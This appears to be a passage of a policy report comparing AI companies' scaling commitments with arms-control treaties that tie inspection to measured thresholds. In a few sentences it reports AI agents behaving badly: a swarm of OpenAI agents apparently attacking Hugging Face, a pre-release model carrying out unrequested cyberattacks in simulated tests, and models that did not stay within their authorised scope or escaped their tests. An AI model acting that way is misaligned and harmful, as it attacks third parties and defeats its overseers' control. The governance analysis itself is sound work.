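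When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it reported both successes and failures under the old policy. The commitment had pushed it to build filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 it activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards and found the burden reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's.

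But the thresholds were far more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that easy tests would eventually stop giving either reassurance or clear signs of danger. Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution. That protected its own models, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

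The safeguards for later levels were a bigger problem. Anthropic had left them largely undefined and thought one company might be unable to provide them alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest standard of protection for model weights was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have redefined the later levels to make them easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Instead, it replaced the pledge with public goals, on which it grades its own progress, and regular risk reports.

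Its main argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because less careful developers would then set the pace of AI development. Suppose a careful developer's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 5% chance. If both go ahead and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. If the careful developer pauses alone and the rival's risk doesn't change, the total falls to 5%. The pause does harm only if it raises the rival's risk by more than 1.9 percentage points, perhaps because the careful company can no longer do leading safety research or influence the rest of the industry. If both pause, both risks disappear for as long as the pause lasts.

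These numbers are invented, and the effect on the rival would be very hard to measure. Anthropic's argument could well be right, but a company that profits from continuing is badly placed to judge it.

Critics also objected that Anthropic had gone back on its word. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and argues in a companion piece that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether that argument is good.

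Karnofsky, who defended the change, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted, though, that people could easily have thought the promise was binding. Comments on the LessWrong version of his post discussed his 2024 primer, and one noted that its promise to delay "if needed" would be odd if it lapsed whenever rivals kept going. But the primer had also warned that such commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone.

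Anthropic never broke its promise to pause, because it changed the rule before any situation required it to pause alone. A written trigger gives others little protection if the party it binds can remove it when it is close to being met.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause.

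Anthropic's clause now works in the opposite direction. The company recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix contains commitments aimed at meeting the recommendations if Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Tech Trenches mocked an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did so, arguing that Anthropic would never have to keep it because at least one rival would never slow down.

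One careless rival can weaken the rules under OpenAI's clause, or prevent the strict rules from ever applying under Anthropic's. Both clauses require a developer to know what its competitors are doing internally, which it usually can't find out. Verification by a body that all the developers trusted would make both clauses more useful, because it would stop a developer from falsely citing a careless rival as an excuse and let it be confident that the others were complying.

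### OpenAI reaches its highest level

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each type of risk. A model at High needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. Critical means a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Under the framework, OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

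An earlier version of the rule, described in the Carnegie Endowment primer, was simpler. OpenAI could develop a model further only if it scored High or below with safeguards in place, and could release it only if it scored Medium or below. The current version does not require a lower score, but OpenAI still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. Six months later, on 7 August, Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September it formally designated the model as Critical, and two days later it began releasing it to selected customers.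 It restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

This is the clearest known case of a company acting on a written trigger at its highest level. OpenAI tightened its controls before the formal finding, as a precautionary rule should require, and limited what it released. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that a pre-release Astra without OpenAI's cyber filters carried out unrequested attacks in 29.2% of runs in simulated tests by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Because the tests ran without those filters, the result does not show whether the safeguards work.

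OpenAI set the level, tested the model, chose when to announce the finding and judged the safeguards. By the time it designated Astra as Critical, the stricter controls were in place and the release was two days away, so the finding probably added little burden. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the finding on purpose. But if a treaty let a party choose when to make its own determination, the party could wait until it had finished whatever the stricter inspections would have exposed.

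OpenAI also took measures in those weeks that don't appear to follow from a capability threshold. In July, it found that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, it said it had paused some training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes. The incident seems to have prompted the pause, although OpenAI was also dealing with Astra's possible Critical status. In September, it shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

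### Anthropic slows down by choice

On 30 November, in his essay on principles for legislation, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions). According to WPXI, he said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Scripps News reported that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

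Anthropic will also wait at least 14 days after training a new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei calls the company's measures "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalise them over time. Diario TI reports that he presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, a six-week delay is a substantial concession, between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. But the delay is hard to confirm because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when its security work is ready. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for the stock market listing. A false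 statement there carries legal risk, so the disclosure is some evidence that the schedule did change.

The table separates the decisions that followed a written trigger from those that companies made at their own discretion.

| Decision | Followed a written capability trigger? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Yes, as a precaution while the evidence was ambiguous |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that lacks stronger controls, August 2026 | Largely, though before the formal finding |
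| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, August 2026 | Apparently not, it followed an incident |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber capabilities, September 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Apparently not |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | No |
| Anthropic adopts the 14-day wait, November 2026 | No, but the wait now begins with each new frontier model |

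The written triggers led to safeguards on particular models, while most decisions to slow down were discretionary. Discretion let the companies respond to dangers that their thresholds had missed, such as agents that escaped their tests. It also leaves them free to stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would halt development if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but only Anthropic can determine whether it believes that. Representative Casar, who wants a ban on AI too powerful to control, responded to Amodei's essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", Common Dreams reported.

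### Why the revision matters

The withdrawn pledge seems to support triggers that bind every competitor. Anthropic itself blames a collective action problem. It thinks the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge their safety arguments, with countries harmonising their standards. In the calculation above, the careful developer's difficulty disappears if the rival pauses too, so a company may be able to keep a promise it couldn't keep alone if its competitors make the same one.

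There is also a good argument for letting developers revise their rules. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared early commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases with known faults and then improves. Waiting for research to mature could take decades. He suggested that critics focus less on how rigorous the first version is and more on how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions. Anthropic did well at least on frequency, publishing five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A treaty that fixed the 2023 thresholds would have tied inspections to biology tests that soon stopped being informative.

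The two arguments apply to different parts of the revision. Anthropic learned that its tests were ambiguous and that no single company could achieve some future safeguards alone, and any sensible agreement would let the parties act on such discoveries. But Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause mainly because competitors had not made the same promise. A mutual obligation might have kept the pledge in place, which better measurement would not have done. The revision therefore supports making triggers binding while letting experts correct the measurements, rather than fixing every detail in a treaty.

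Even a treaty might not have saved the pledge. If a capable developer operated in a country outside the agreement, the members would face the same careless rival and might want the same release from their commitments.

### What would carry over to states

Governments can borrow the companies' approach to ambiguous evidence. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards without being sure it had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI strengthened its controls when it could not rule out Critical capability. A treaty could move to stricter verification unless the evidence showed that capability was still below the trigger level. That would be harder to agree on, because a company that is too cautious burdens itself, while a government that insists on caution may burden a rival.

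The commitments also suggest that a known threshold encourages preparation. Anthropic developed better filters because it had promised to have them. An inspection agency with an agreed trigger level would have a similar reason to prepare its equipment early, and probably a stronger case for funding.

A tightening clause also requires less than a promise to pause. A company under inspection can keep developing its model, so the pressure to abandon the clause should be weaker than the pressure that ended Anthropic's pledge. But companies choose their own reviewers and can remove secrets from what they publish, whereas a government would have to open its sites to inspectors who answer in part to a rival. The companies' experience is therefore little evidence of whether a government would accept such inspections.

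Governments don't compete for engineers and customers as AI companies do, least of all in military work, so the market pressure that encourages companies to adopt responsible practices doesn't apply to them. Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies then took more interest in that practice. Governments also have no higher authority to enforce the rules they write for themselves, as California does for AI companies.

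States can't revise a treaty five times in five months either, unless they let a technical body correct the measurements while keeping the obligations under joint control. That would also prevent one party from rewriting the rule alone. A party could still withdraw, however, so the length of the notice period matters a great deal. Suppose stricter inspection begins at a time horizon of 16 hours and time horizons double every 4 months. With six months' notice, a government could announce its withdrawal when the best models reached about 5.7 hours and leave the treaty just as stricter inspection began. With two years' notice, it would have had to decide when the best models reached 15 minutes, long before it could know who would be ahead at 16 hours.

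## What happened when earlier treaties tied inspection to measured levels?

Governments have agreed on levels at which inspection becomes stricter for nuclear tests, nuclear material, chemical plants and military exercises. In most of these agreements, a larger quantity brings stricter duties without another negotiation. Their weakness is that the party facing inspection is always the first to report the quantity.

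### The planned yield of a nuclear test

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons (equal to 150,000 tonnes of TNT). The treaty did not enter into force for sixteen years. Its original text let each side check the other only with its own equipment, such as distant seismometers. In 1990 the two governments added a protocol that also let in each other's inspectors (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1974). The inspectors' powers depended on the planned yield of each test.

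| Planned yield | What the other side could do |
|---|---|
| 35 kilotons or less | Use its own distant equipment |
| Above 35, up to 50 kilotons | Also inspect the site and check the tester's data about it |
| Above 50 kilotons | Also measure the yield, with sensors in a hole near the explosion and at seismic stations in the tester's country |

Above 50 kilotons, the other side had to choose between the site inspection and the sensors near the explosion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes that the two countries had never before agreed to share data about their testing programmes.

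By 1 June each year, each government had to announce how many tests above each level it planned for the next year. At least 200 days before each test that was open to inspection, it had to describe the test to the other side, which had 20 days to choose, without the tester's consent, which of its rights to use. If the tester later raised a planned yield from 50 kilotons or less to more than 50, the other side could choose again, and the test had to wait at least 180 days.

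The testing country supplied the planned yield, so without further rules it could have avoided measurement by declaring 49 kilotons every time. In each of the first five years, if a country carried out fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons, the other could still measure two of its largest tests. From the sixth year, the guarantee fell to one test. If a country postponed a small test to the following year after hearing that the other side wanted to measure it, the other side could measure it then, in addition to the usual tests. A country also couldn't split a large test into small ones set off together, because explosions within a two-kilometre circle and a tenth of a second counted as a single test with their yields added up.

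The guaranteed measurements also let each side improve its instruments by comparing readings from its distant seismometers with those from its on-site sensors. This seems to be the protocol's most useful idea for AI. If inspectors could examine a few models every year, whether or not anyone reported crossing a threshold, they would learn how good their tests were before much depended on them.

The protocol had little time to fail. Its inspection rights covered only tests held at least 200 days after it entered into force, so they began at the end of June 1991. The Soviet Union had held its last test in October 1990, and the United States stopped testing in September 1992. The levels therefore governed about fifteen months of American testing and no Soviet tests. A false declaration during those months would also have been risky, because distant seismometers can record an explosion and allow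 a rough estimate of its yield, though they can't show what the tester had planned.

### Inspection time that grows with the material

Countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under agreements modeled on INFCIRC/153. According to the text reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Safeguards* (2026), these inspections are meant to detect in good time if a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

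The model agreement uses a formula where most treaties would list levels. It measures material in *effective kilograms*, which reflect how useful the material would be for a weapon. Each kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, inspectors multiply the mass in kilograms by the square of the enrichment, expressed as a fraction, so 100 kilograms at 90% count as 81 effective kilograms and 100 kilograms at 20% count as 4.

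For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and has more than five effective kilograms, the IAEA text caps routine inspection at:

maximum person-days per year = 30 × √E, but never less than 450

Here E is the plant's stock or its yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger, and a person-day is one inspector on site for up to eight hours. If a plant handles 400 kilograms of plutonium, the maximum is 30 × √400, or 600 person-days. If it expands to 1,600 kilograms, the maximum rises to 30 × √1,600, or 1,200. The state has already agreed to that increase, so it needs no further approval.

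However, only the maximum amount of inspection rises. The IAEA decides how much of that allowance to use, based on the form of the material, the quality of the state's own accounts and several other factors, and it must inspect no more than necessary. The state has to allow more inspection as its plant grows, but the other parties have no guarantee that inspectors will do more. A tightening clause meant to guarantee a given detection probability would also need to set a minimum amount of inspection.

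The square-root rule would also suit AI badly. Quadrupling the plutonium only doubles the maximum inspection time, so the maximum per kilogram falls from 1.5 person-days to 0.75. This is reasonable if a large store takes less work per kilogram to check than a small one. But in the invented schedule for AI data centres, visits had to triple while the required detection probability less than doubled.

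A smooth formula has one clear advantage over a level. At 400 kilograms, one more kilogram adds less than a person-day to the maximum inspection effort, so an operator gains almost nothing by holding back. This advantage disappears at the bottom of the scale, where a plant with five effective kilograms or less can receive at most one routine inspection a year, but a plutonium plant with slightly more can receive up to 450 person-days of inspection.

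The state supplies these figures too, by keeping accounts and reporting changes. Inspectors can count, weigh and sample the material themselves, which they could never do with a planned yield, but they can check only material that the state declares. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The formula did not cover undeclared material, and visits to declared data centres would likewise not cover a secret one.

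Two smaller provisions bear on how an AI clause might be written. Safeguards on a batch of material end when the IAEA, not the inspected state, determines that the material has been used up or diluted too far to be of use. Inspection time can grow automatically, but if the IAEA's Board of Governors adds a material to the list of those covered, the addition binds a state with an existing agreement only once that state accepts it. An AI agreement with the same rule would let each government decide whether a new kind of chip counted.

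### A protocol that switched off its own alarm

The closest precedent for a tightening clause is an attachment to these nuclear agreements called the small quantities protocol, in use since 1971. It suspends most of the detailed safeguards duties for a state with very little nuclear material, "until such time as" the state exceeds stated limits. These are:

- one kilogram of plutonium, or a larger weight of enriched uranium that depends on its enrichment
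- ten tonnes of natural uranium
- twenty tonnes of depleted uranium
- twenty tonnes of thorium

Under the original version, the duties would also resume if the state had nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. On paper, this arrangement has everything a tightening clause needs: a weight as the indicator, limits set in the text, and full duties that return without a vote.

In practice, the outside world had to rely on the state to announce that it had crossed a limit. States with a protocol didn't have to tell the IAEA how much material they held. They only had to give six months' notice before putting material into a facility, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Closes Safeguards Loophole* (2005). In a report to its members that year, the IAEA explained that among the duties the protocol suspended were those to provide the reports and access it needed to check whether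 a state qualified for the protocol and continued to qualify.

Drafters of an AI treaty could easily repeat that mistake. If they wanted a mild first step, they might postpone both chip registers and model tests until capability reached a set level, but they would then have no independent way to tell when it had.

In June 2005 the Board agreed that the protocol was a weakness in the system. It revised the standard text that September, when 76 states had a protocol in force. Under the new version, published in the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), states must give the IAEA an initial report on their material and let inspectors verify it. The trigger for facilities also comes earlier, when a state decides to build one rather than when material is about to arrive. States that have or plan a facility can no longer get a protocol.

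The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had wanted to abolish the protocol. *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East*, a report from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says the agency preferred abolition because it could then treat all states equally. The larger difficulty, according to the report, was that the revision applied to new protocols, but the director general had to write to every state with an old one and ask it to amend or give up its terms. The clause could tighten automatically as long as it was well drafted, but correcting a flaw in the drafting required the consent of each state that benefited from it.

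Saudi Arabia signed the old version on 16 June 2005, three months before the Board revised the standard text. AFP's *UN Atomic Agency Signs Limited Inspection Agreement With Saudi Arabia* (2005) reported that the signing followed months of haggling and resistance from the United States, the European Union and Australia. The Saudis refused to allow some form of monitoring as a compromise. Fox News' *IAEA exempts Saudis from nuke inspections* reported that the Board had misgivings but no choice, and that there was little concern that the kingdom was trying to make nuclear arms.

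Saudi Arabia kept the old terms for years before its energy minister announced, in September 2023, that it had decided to give them up and apply full safeguards. Washington Institute's *Saudi Arabia Signals It Will Accept Stricter Nuclear Inspections* read this as a concession in the kingdom's bargaining over normal relations with Israel. The change took effect on 31 December 2024, more than nineteen years after the Board had called the old version a weakness. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2024) records it as a Saudi decision followed by an exchange of letters and does not mention a limit. So in the best-known case, stricter duties came through diplomacy, although the text had a trigger meant to impose them.

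### Separate levels for chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets different levels for reporting and inspection. It sorts chemicals into schedules, roughly by how much they matter for weapons and how widely industry uses them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the levels for Schedule 2, which covers chemicals with a real weapons risk and limited commercial use. Acts Online's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* and India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention give the levels for chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

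| Chemicals | A plant declares above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, marked as most dangerous | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other Schedule 2A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Plants must be reported at a lower level of output than the one that triggers inspection, which gives inspectors a list of places to watch. A plant that makes five tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical receives no routine visits, but its government has already reported its name, address and capacity. If output passes ten tonnes, the plant becomes open to inspection without any negotiation. An AI treaty could do the same by requiring compute reports well below the level that triggers inspection.

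The Schedule 2 levels apply to any of the previous three calendar years as well as to plans for the next, so a plant can still be inspected after a year of low production. A plant that made 12 tonnes of a 2B chemical in 2023 and 5 tonnes a year afterwards would have remained open to routine inspection through 2026. This prevents a plant from avoiding inspection by briefly cutting production. An AI agreement might set a similar waiting period before relaxing a step.

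The parties agreed that crossing the level would automatically create a duty to admit inspectors, but left the frequency of visits to judgement within limits. On their first visit, inspectors assess the risk, including how toxic the chemicals are and how easily the plant could switch to making weapons, and this guides how often they return. They can visit no more than twice a year, normally for up to 96 hours each time, and must give at least 48 hours' notice.

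Each plant reports its own output figures, through its government. According to UK government (2016) guidance for operators, inspectors essentially aim to verify the accuracy of the operator's declaration. A plant that makes 9 tonnes looks the same from outside as one that makes 11, and inspectors have no routine right to enter the 9-tonne plant to check. Production could also be split, because Schedule 2 levels apply to each plant within a site. Two neighbouring plants making 9 tonnes each would both stay below the 10-tonne level, although the site made 18. The negotiators of the nuclear test protocol had closed the equivalent gap with their rule on explosions set off together.

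A country that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, to which the tonnage levels do not apply. No state did so in the convention's first 25 years. Because these inspections require one government to publicly accuse another, they seem a poor substitute for routine visits.

### Zapad 2017 and the 13,000 troops

Most European states, along with the United States and Canada, share information about their military exercises under the Vienna Document. The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* calls it "a political agreement, not an international treaty". A government must give notice six weeks before an exercise with more than 9,000 troops, and must invite foreign observers if the number reaches 13,000. Observers must also be invited if the exercise involves 300 battle tanks or 500 armoured combat vehicles, according to War on the Rocks.

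In September 2017, Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise called Zapad ("West"). Belarus notified the other states that 12,700 troops would take part, and NATO (2017) reported that the Russian defence ministry also announced 250 tanks. These figures were 300 soldiers and 50 tanks below the levels at which observers had to be invited. TASS's *West-2017 military drills purely defensive* (2017) reported Russia's position that the number was below 13,000 and it had no duty to invite anyone. Russian officers did hold a briefing at NATO headquarters beforehand.

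*Zapad-2017* (2017), from the London defence institute RUSI, argued that the two governments had announced a figure of 12,700 to avoid foreign monitoring. The Helsinki Commission (2018), a US government body that follows security in Europe, reported that Western officials had publicly suggested the same.

The best evidence that the figure was too low is a list of units in RUSI's *RDS Special*, compiled from official statements and other public sources. Its total is about 48,000 troops, of whom about 23,000 exercised in the areas officially reserved for Zapad. Even the smaller count is about 10,000 above the level that requires observers.

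Western commentators had also made mistakes. Western reports before the exercise suggested 75,000 to 100,000 Russian soldiers, according to Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope*. Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) judged afterwards that the real numbers were unconfirmed but almost certainly lower. ZOiS (2017), a Berlin institute for East European studies, also thought the forecast of 100,000 was flawed, partly because it ignored the difference between active forces and accompanying ones such as the National Guard. But ZOiS was almost certain that the real figure exceeded 12,700.

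Russia and Belarus therefore probably understated the exercise. It is harder to prove that they chose the figure to avoid observers, but Russia's past declarations suggest they did. NATO officials told War on the Rocks that Russia had declared every exercise since 1991 to be below 13,000 troops, although it has the largest armed forces in Europe. Western armies had recently admitted observers to an American-led exercise of about 25,000. The officials were hardly neutral, and a government may lawfully keep an exercise small because it dislikes observers, but misreporting the size would be a breach.

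A large military exercise is fairly visible, unlike the output of a chemical plant, and outsiders counted units from open sources. But they had no way to make their count official. Whether observers came depended on the host's own figure, so the stricter duty never took effect. Much of the argument was also about which troops to count, since the estimate roughly doubles if it includes those who exercised elsewhere at the same time.

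Revising the levels was no easier. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) described a resolution that called for lower thresholds, and noted that the last comprehensive update dated from 1999. Five years after the resolution, the observation level was still 13,000 troops. Some treaties let the parties change such figures by a simplified procedure, but changes to the Vienna Document require consensus, so any state that prefers the old level can block a new one.

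### How far the precedents carry over to AI

| Agreement | Did duties rise without a new decision? | Who supplied the number? | Could outsiders see a crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban protocol | Yes, if the other side used its rights | The tester | Roughly, after the explosion |
| Safeguards formula | The ceiling did, and the IAEA chose the actual effort | The state, checked by inspectors | Hardly, without access |
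| Small quantities protocol | On paper | The state | No, until the 2005 revision |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, with inspectors judging how often to visit | The plant, through its government | Hardly, without access |
| Vienna Document | On paper | The state holding the exercise | Largely, but nobody could rule on it |

In all five precedents, a party's measured level affects only its own duties. A larger Russian exercise, for example, brings observers to Russia but does not change France's duties. These precedents would not support an AI clause that tightened inspection everywhere once one country's developer crossed a trigger level. Drafters who wanted to stay close to them would apply each step only to the party whose developer crossed the level, but this would penalise the country in the lead.

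The quantities are also physical, and their significance does not change over time. A kilogram of plutonium is as useful for a weapon today as it was in 1971, so the negotiators who chose that limit did not have to guess how useful a kilogram would be in 2026. AI capability has to be inferred from tests, which become outdated within a few years or even months. METR's estimates of a single model's time horizon differed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR scored cheating, a far wider spread than honest weighings of the same plutonium could produce.

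Chips and electricity are physical too, so a treaty could count chips in a country or operations in a training run instead of relying on test scores. This would work as far as the counting goes. Inspectors can count chips in a hall much as they count fuel rods in a store, and large data centres are easier to see from above than a few kilograms of metal. Different chips are also easy to compare, because engineers can measure how fast each one calculates. The H100-equivalent, which MIRI uses in its limit on unmonitored clusters, puts chips on a common scale, as the effective kilogram does for nuclear material.

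The reply is weaker on what the count means. The effective kilogram works because physics fixes how much more useful highly enriched uranium is for a weapon than less enriched uranium. A similar unit for AI would have to weight each operation by the quality of the algorithms, and that weight changes every year by an amount nobody knows precisely. If bomb designers had needed a third as much material each year, as AI developers might need a third as much compute, the one-kilogram limit should have fallen to about 111 grams after two years and about 12 grams after four. A compute protocol would need its numbers changed almost every year, whereas the small quantities protocol needed one major repair in its first 34 years.

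Troops are physical too, but governments still disagreed about which soldiers belonged to the Zapad exercise. AI inspectors would face the same question about chips. A developer might train a model on 60,000 chips, use another 40,000 nearby to generate its training data, and declare only the first group. The European Union already counts both kinds of compute towards its threshold. An agreement between rivals would need a definition at least as plain as the two-kilometre, tenth-of-a-second rule.

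## Do pre-agreed triggers prevent deadlock over renegotiation?

A pre-agreed trigger can stop one government from blocking a stricter step that the treaty already contains. But the parties still have to agree on the trigger level before they sign, and a government that dislikes the result can later dispute whether the trigger was met or refuse to carry out the step. Trade talks in 2008 failed over a trigger level, and since 2025 governments have disputed whether United Nations (UN) sanctions on Iran automatically returned.

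### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan wrote in the 1980s about a *veil of uncertainty*. People who don't know how a rule will affect them tend to judge it by how it treats everyone, so they can agree on rules they would later fight over.

Suppose two governments are considering a clause under which only the first country to cross the trigger level faces stricter inspection. In this invented example, inspection costs that country 4, in any unit, and its rival gains 6 from the access. If a government thinks it has a probability q of crossing first, it expects signing to be worth:

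6(1 − q) − 4q

This is positive if q is below 0.6, so two evenly matched governments would both sign. Once one of them has crossed the level, its q is 1 and it would lose 4 under the clause, so it would refuse the same terms if they were offered then. A government that starts with q at 0.8 would refuse from the beginning, because it expects to lose 2. But its rival expects to gain 4, so the rival could offer a concession worth 3 and leave both better off.

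If the stricter step applies to both countries no matter which crosses first, each loses 4 and gains 6, and q no longer matters. The veil is therefore most useful for a clause that inspects only the leader. A leader would still favor an equal rule less than its rival would, because it has more secrets to protect and less to learn.

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, starts from similar uncertainty but reaches a different solution. In her model, governments are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains and learn this through experience. The less they know at first, the more they prefer a limited term followed by renegotiation. Her case study is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members extended it indefinitely in 1995 after an initial 25 years. On this view, uncertainty makes it easier for governments to sign a treaty they can revise, but not necessarily one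 that commits them now to a response to events many years away.

However, *Loosening the Ties that Bind* also finds that renegotiation is less attractive when there is a lot of noise, meaning changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. Noise makes it hard to learn whether the agreement is working. An AI treaty would probably have this problem, because two years without a discovered violation could mean that inspections deter cheating or that they miss it. The parties could schedule a review but keep the tightening clause in force unless they agreed to change it. A government that wanted milder terms would then have to persuade the others rather than wait for the old terms to expire.

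Parties also learn over time which of them an agreement favours. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, model an agreement that favours one party, although neither knows which at first, and that either can leave at any time. Each party joins if it is optimistic enough that it is the favoured one, and leaves once it is convinced enough that it isn't. Vague terms slow this learning and make the agreement last longer. A tightening clause needs a precise trigger and regular measurements, so the likely loser would keep learning where it stood while it could still withdraw.

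Experience with a treaty may also lead states to demand new terms. In *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue that states renegotiate these agreements when they learn more about the legal and political consequences of their commitments. The first determination under a tightening clause would teach governments a great deal about those consequences, so pressure to renegotiate might be greatest just after the first strict step begins.

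### When the leader expects to cross first

If Chinese AI developers are about six and a half months behind American ones, as ChinaTalk's estimate implies, the United States can guess that it will reach the trigger first. Suppose the gap changes at random and is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 6 months after one year and 12 months after four. The leader then has an 86% chance of reaching the trigger first if it is one year away and a 71% chance if it is four years away. Both are too high for the government in the example to sign. These standard deviations are invented, but the calculation suggests that the parties would have to choose a very distant trigger to be properly uncertain about who would reach it first.

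Countries can also guess from the indicator which of them will reach the trigger first. A country with far more chips than its rival will expect to cross a compute threshold first, even if the rival's models are nearly as good.

A leader might still sign because it fears an unrestrained race. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a proposed technology, flexHEGs for short, in which a processor added to each AI chip could prove what the chip is doing or enforce rules on it. An appendix models two powers deciding whether to keep to an agreement worth 1 to each. A power that breaks it first can expect:

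value of winning the race × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to defect wins

Cooperation is stable if the expected payoff from racing is below 1, the value of the agreement. In an example where winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, cooperation is stable as long as the first to defect has less than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie treat joining the agreement as the same choice, except that the leader starts with better odds. With an 80% chance of winning, the leader would expect 1.08 from racing and would stay out. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08.

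In the model, losing to a rival is no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic and that correcting it could make racing more tempting. Still, concessions from the rival and fear of a race seem to be more reliable reasons for the leader to consent than doubt about who is ahead.

### Longer agreements, harder bargaining

States can take longer to reach an agreement if they expect it to last. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, separates negotiating a deal from enforcing it. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more to lose by cheating, which makes enforcement easier. But they also gain more from favourable terms, so they bargain harder at the start.

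In his model, two states prefer different deals and each waits for the other to give in. If they don't settle at once, the expected delay in years is:

delay = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x is what the first state gets each year from the deal it prefers, and y is what it gets from the other deal. c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount future benefits. The table shows how the delay changes if both states have the same costs.

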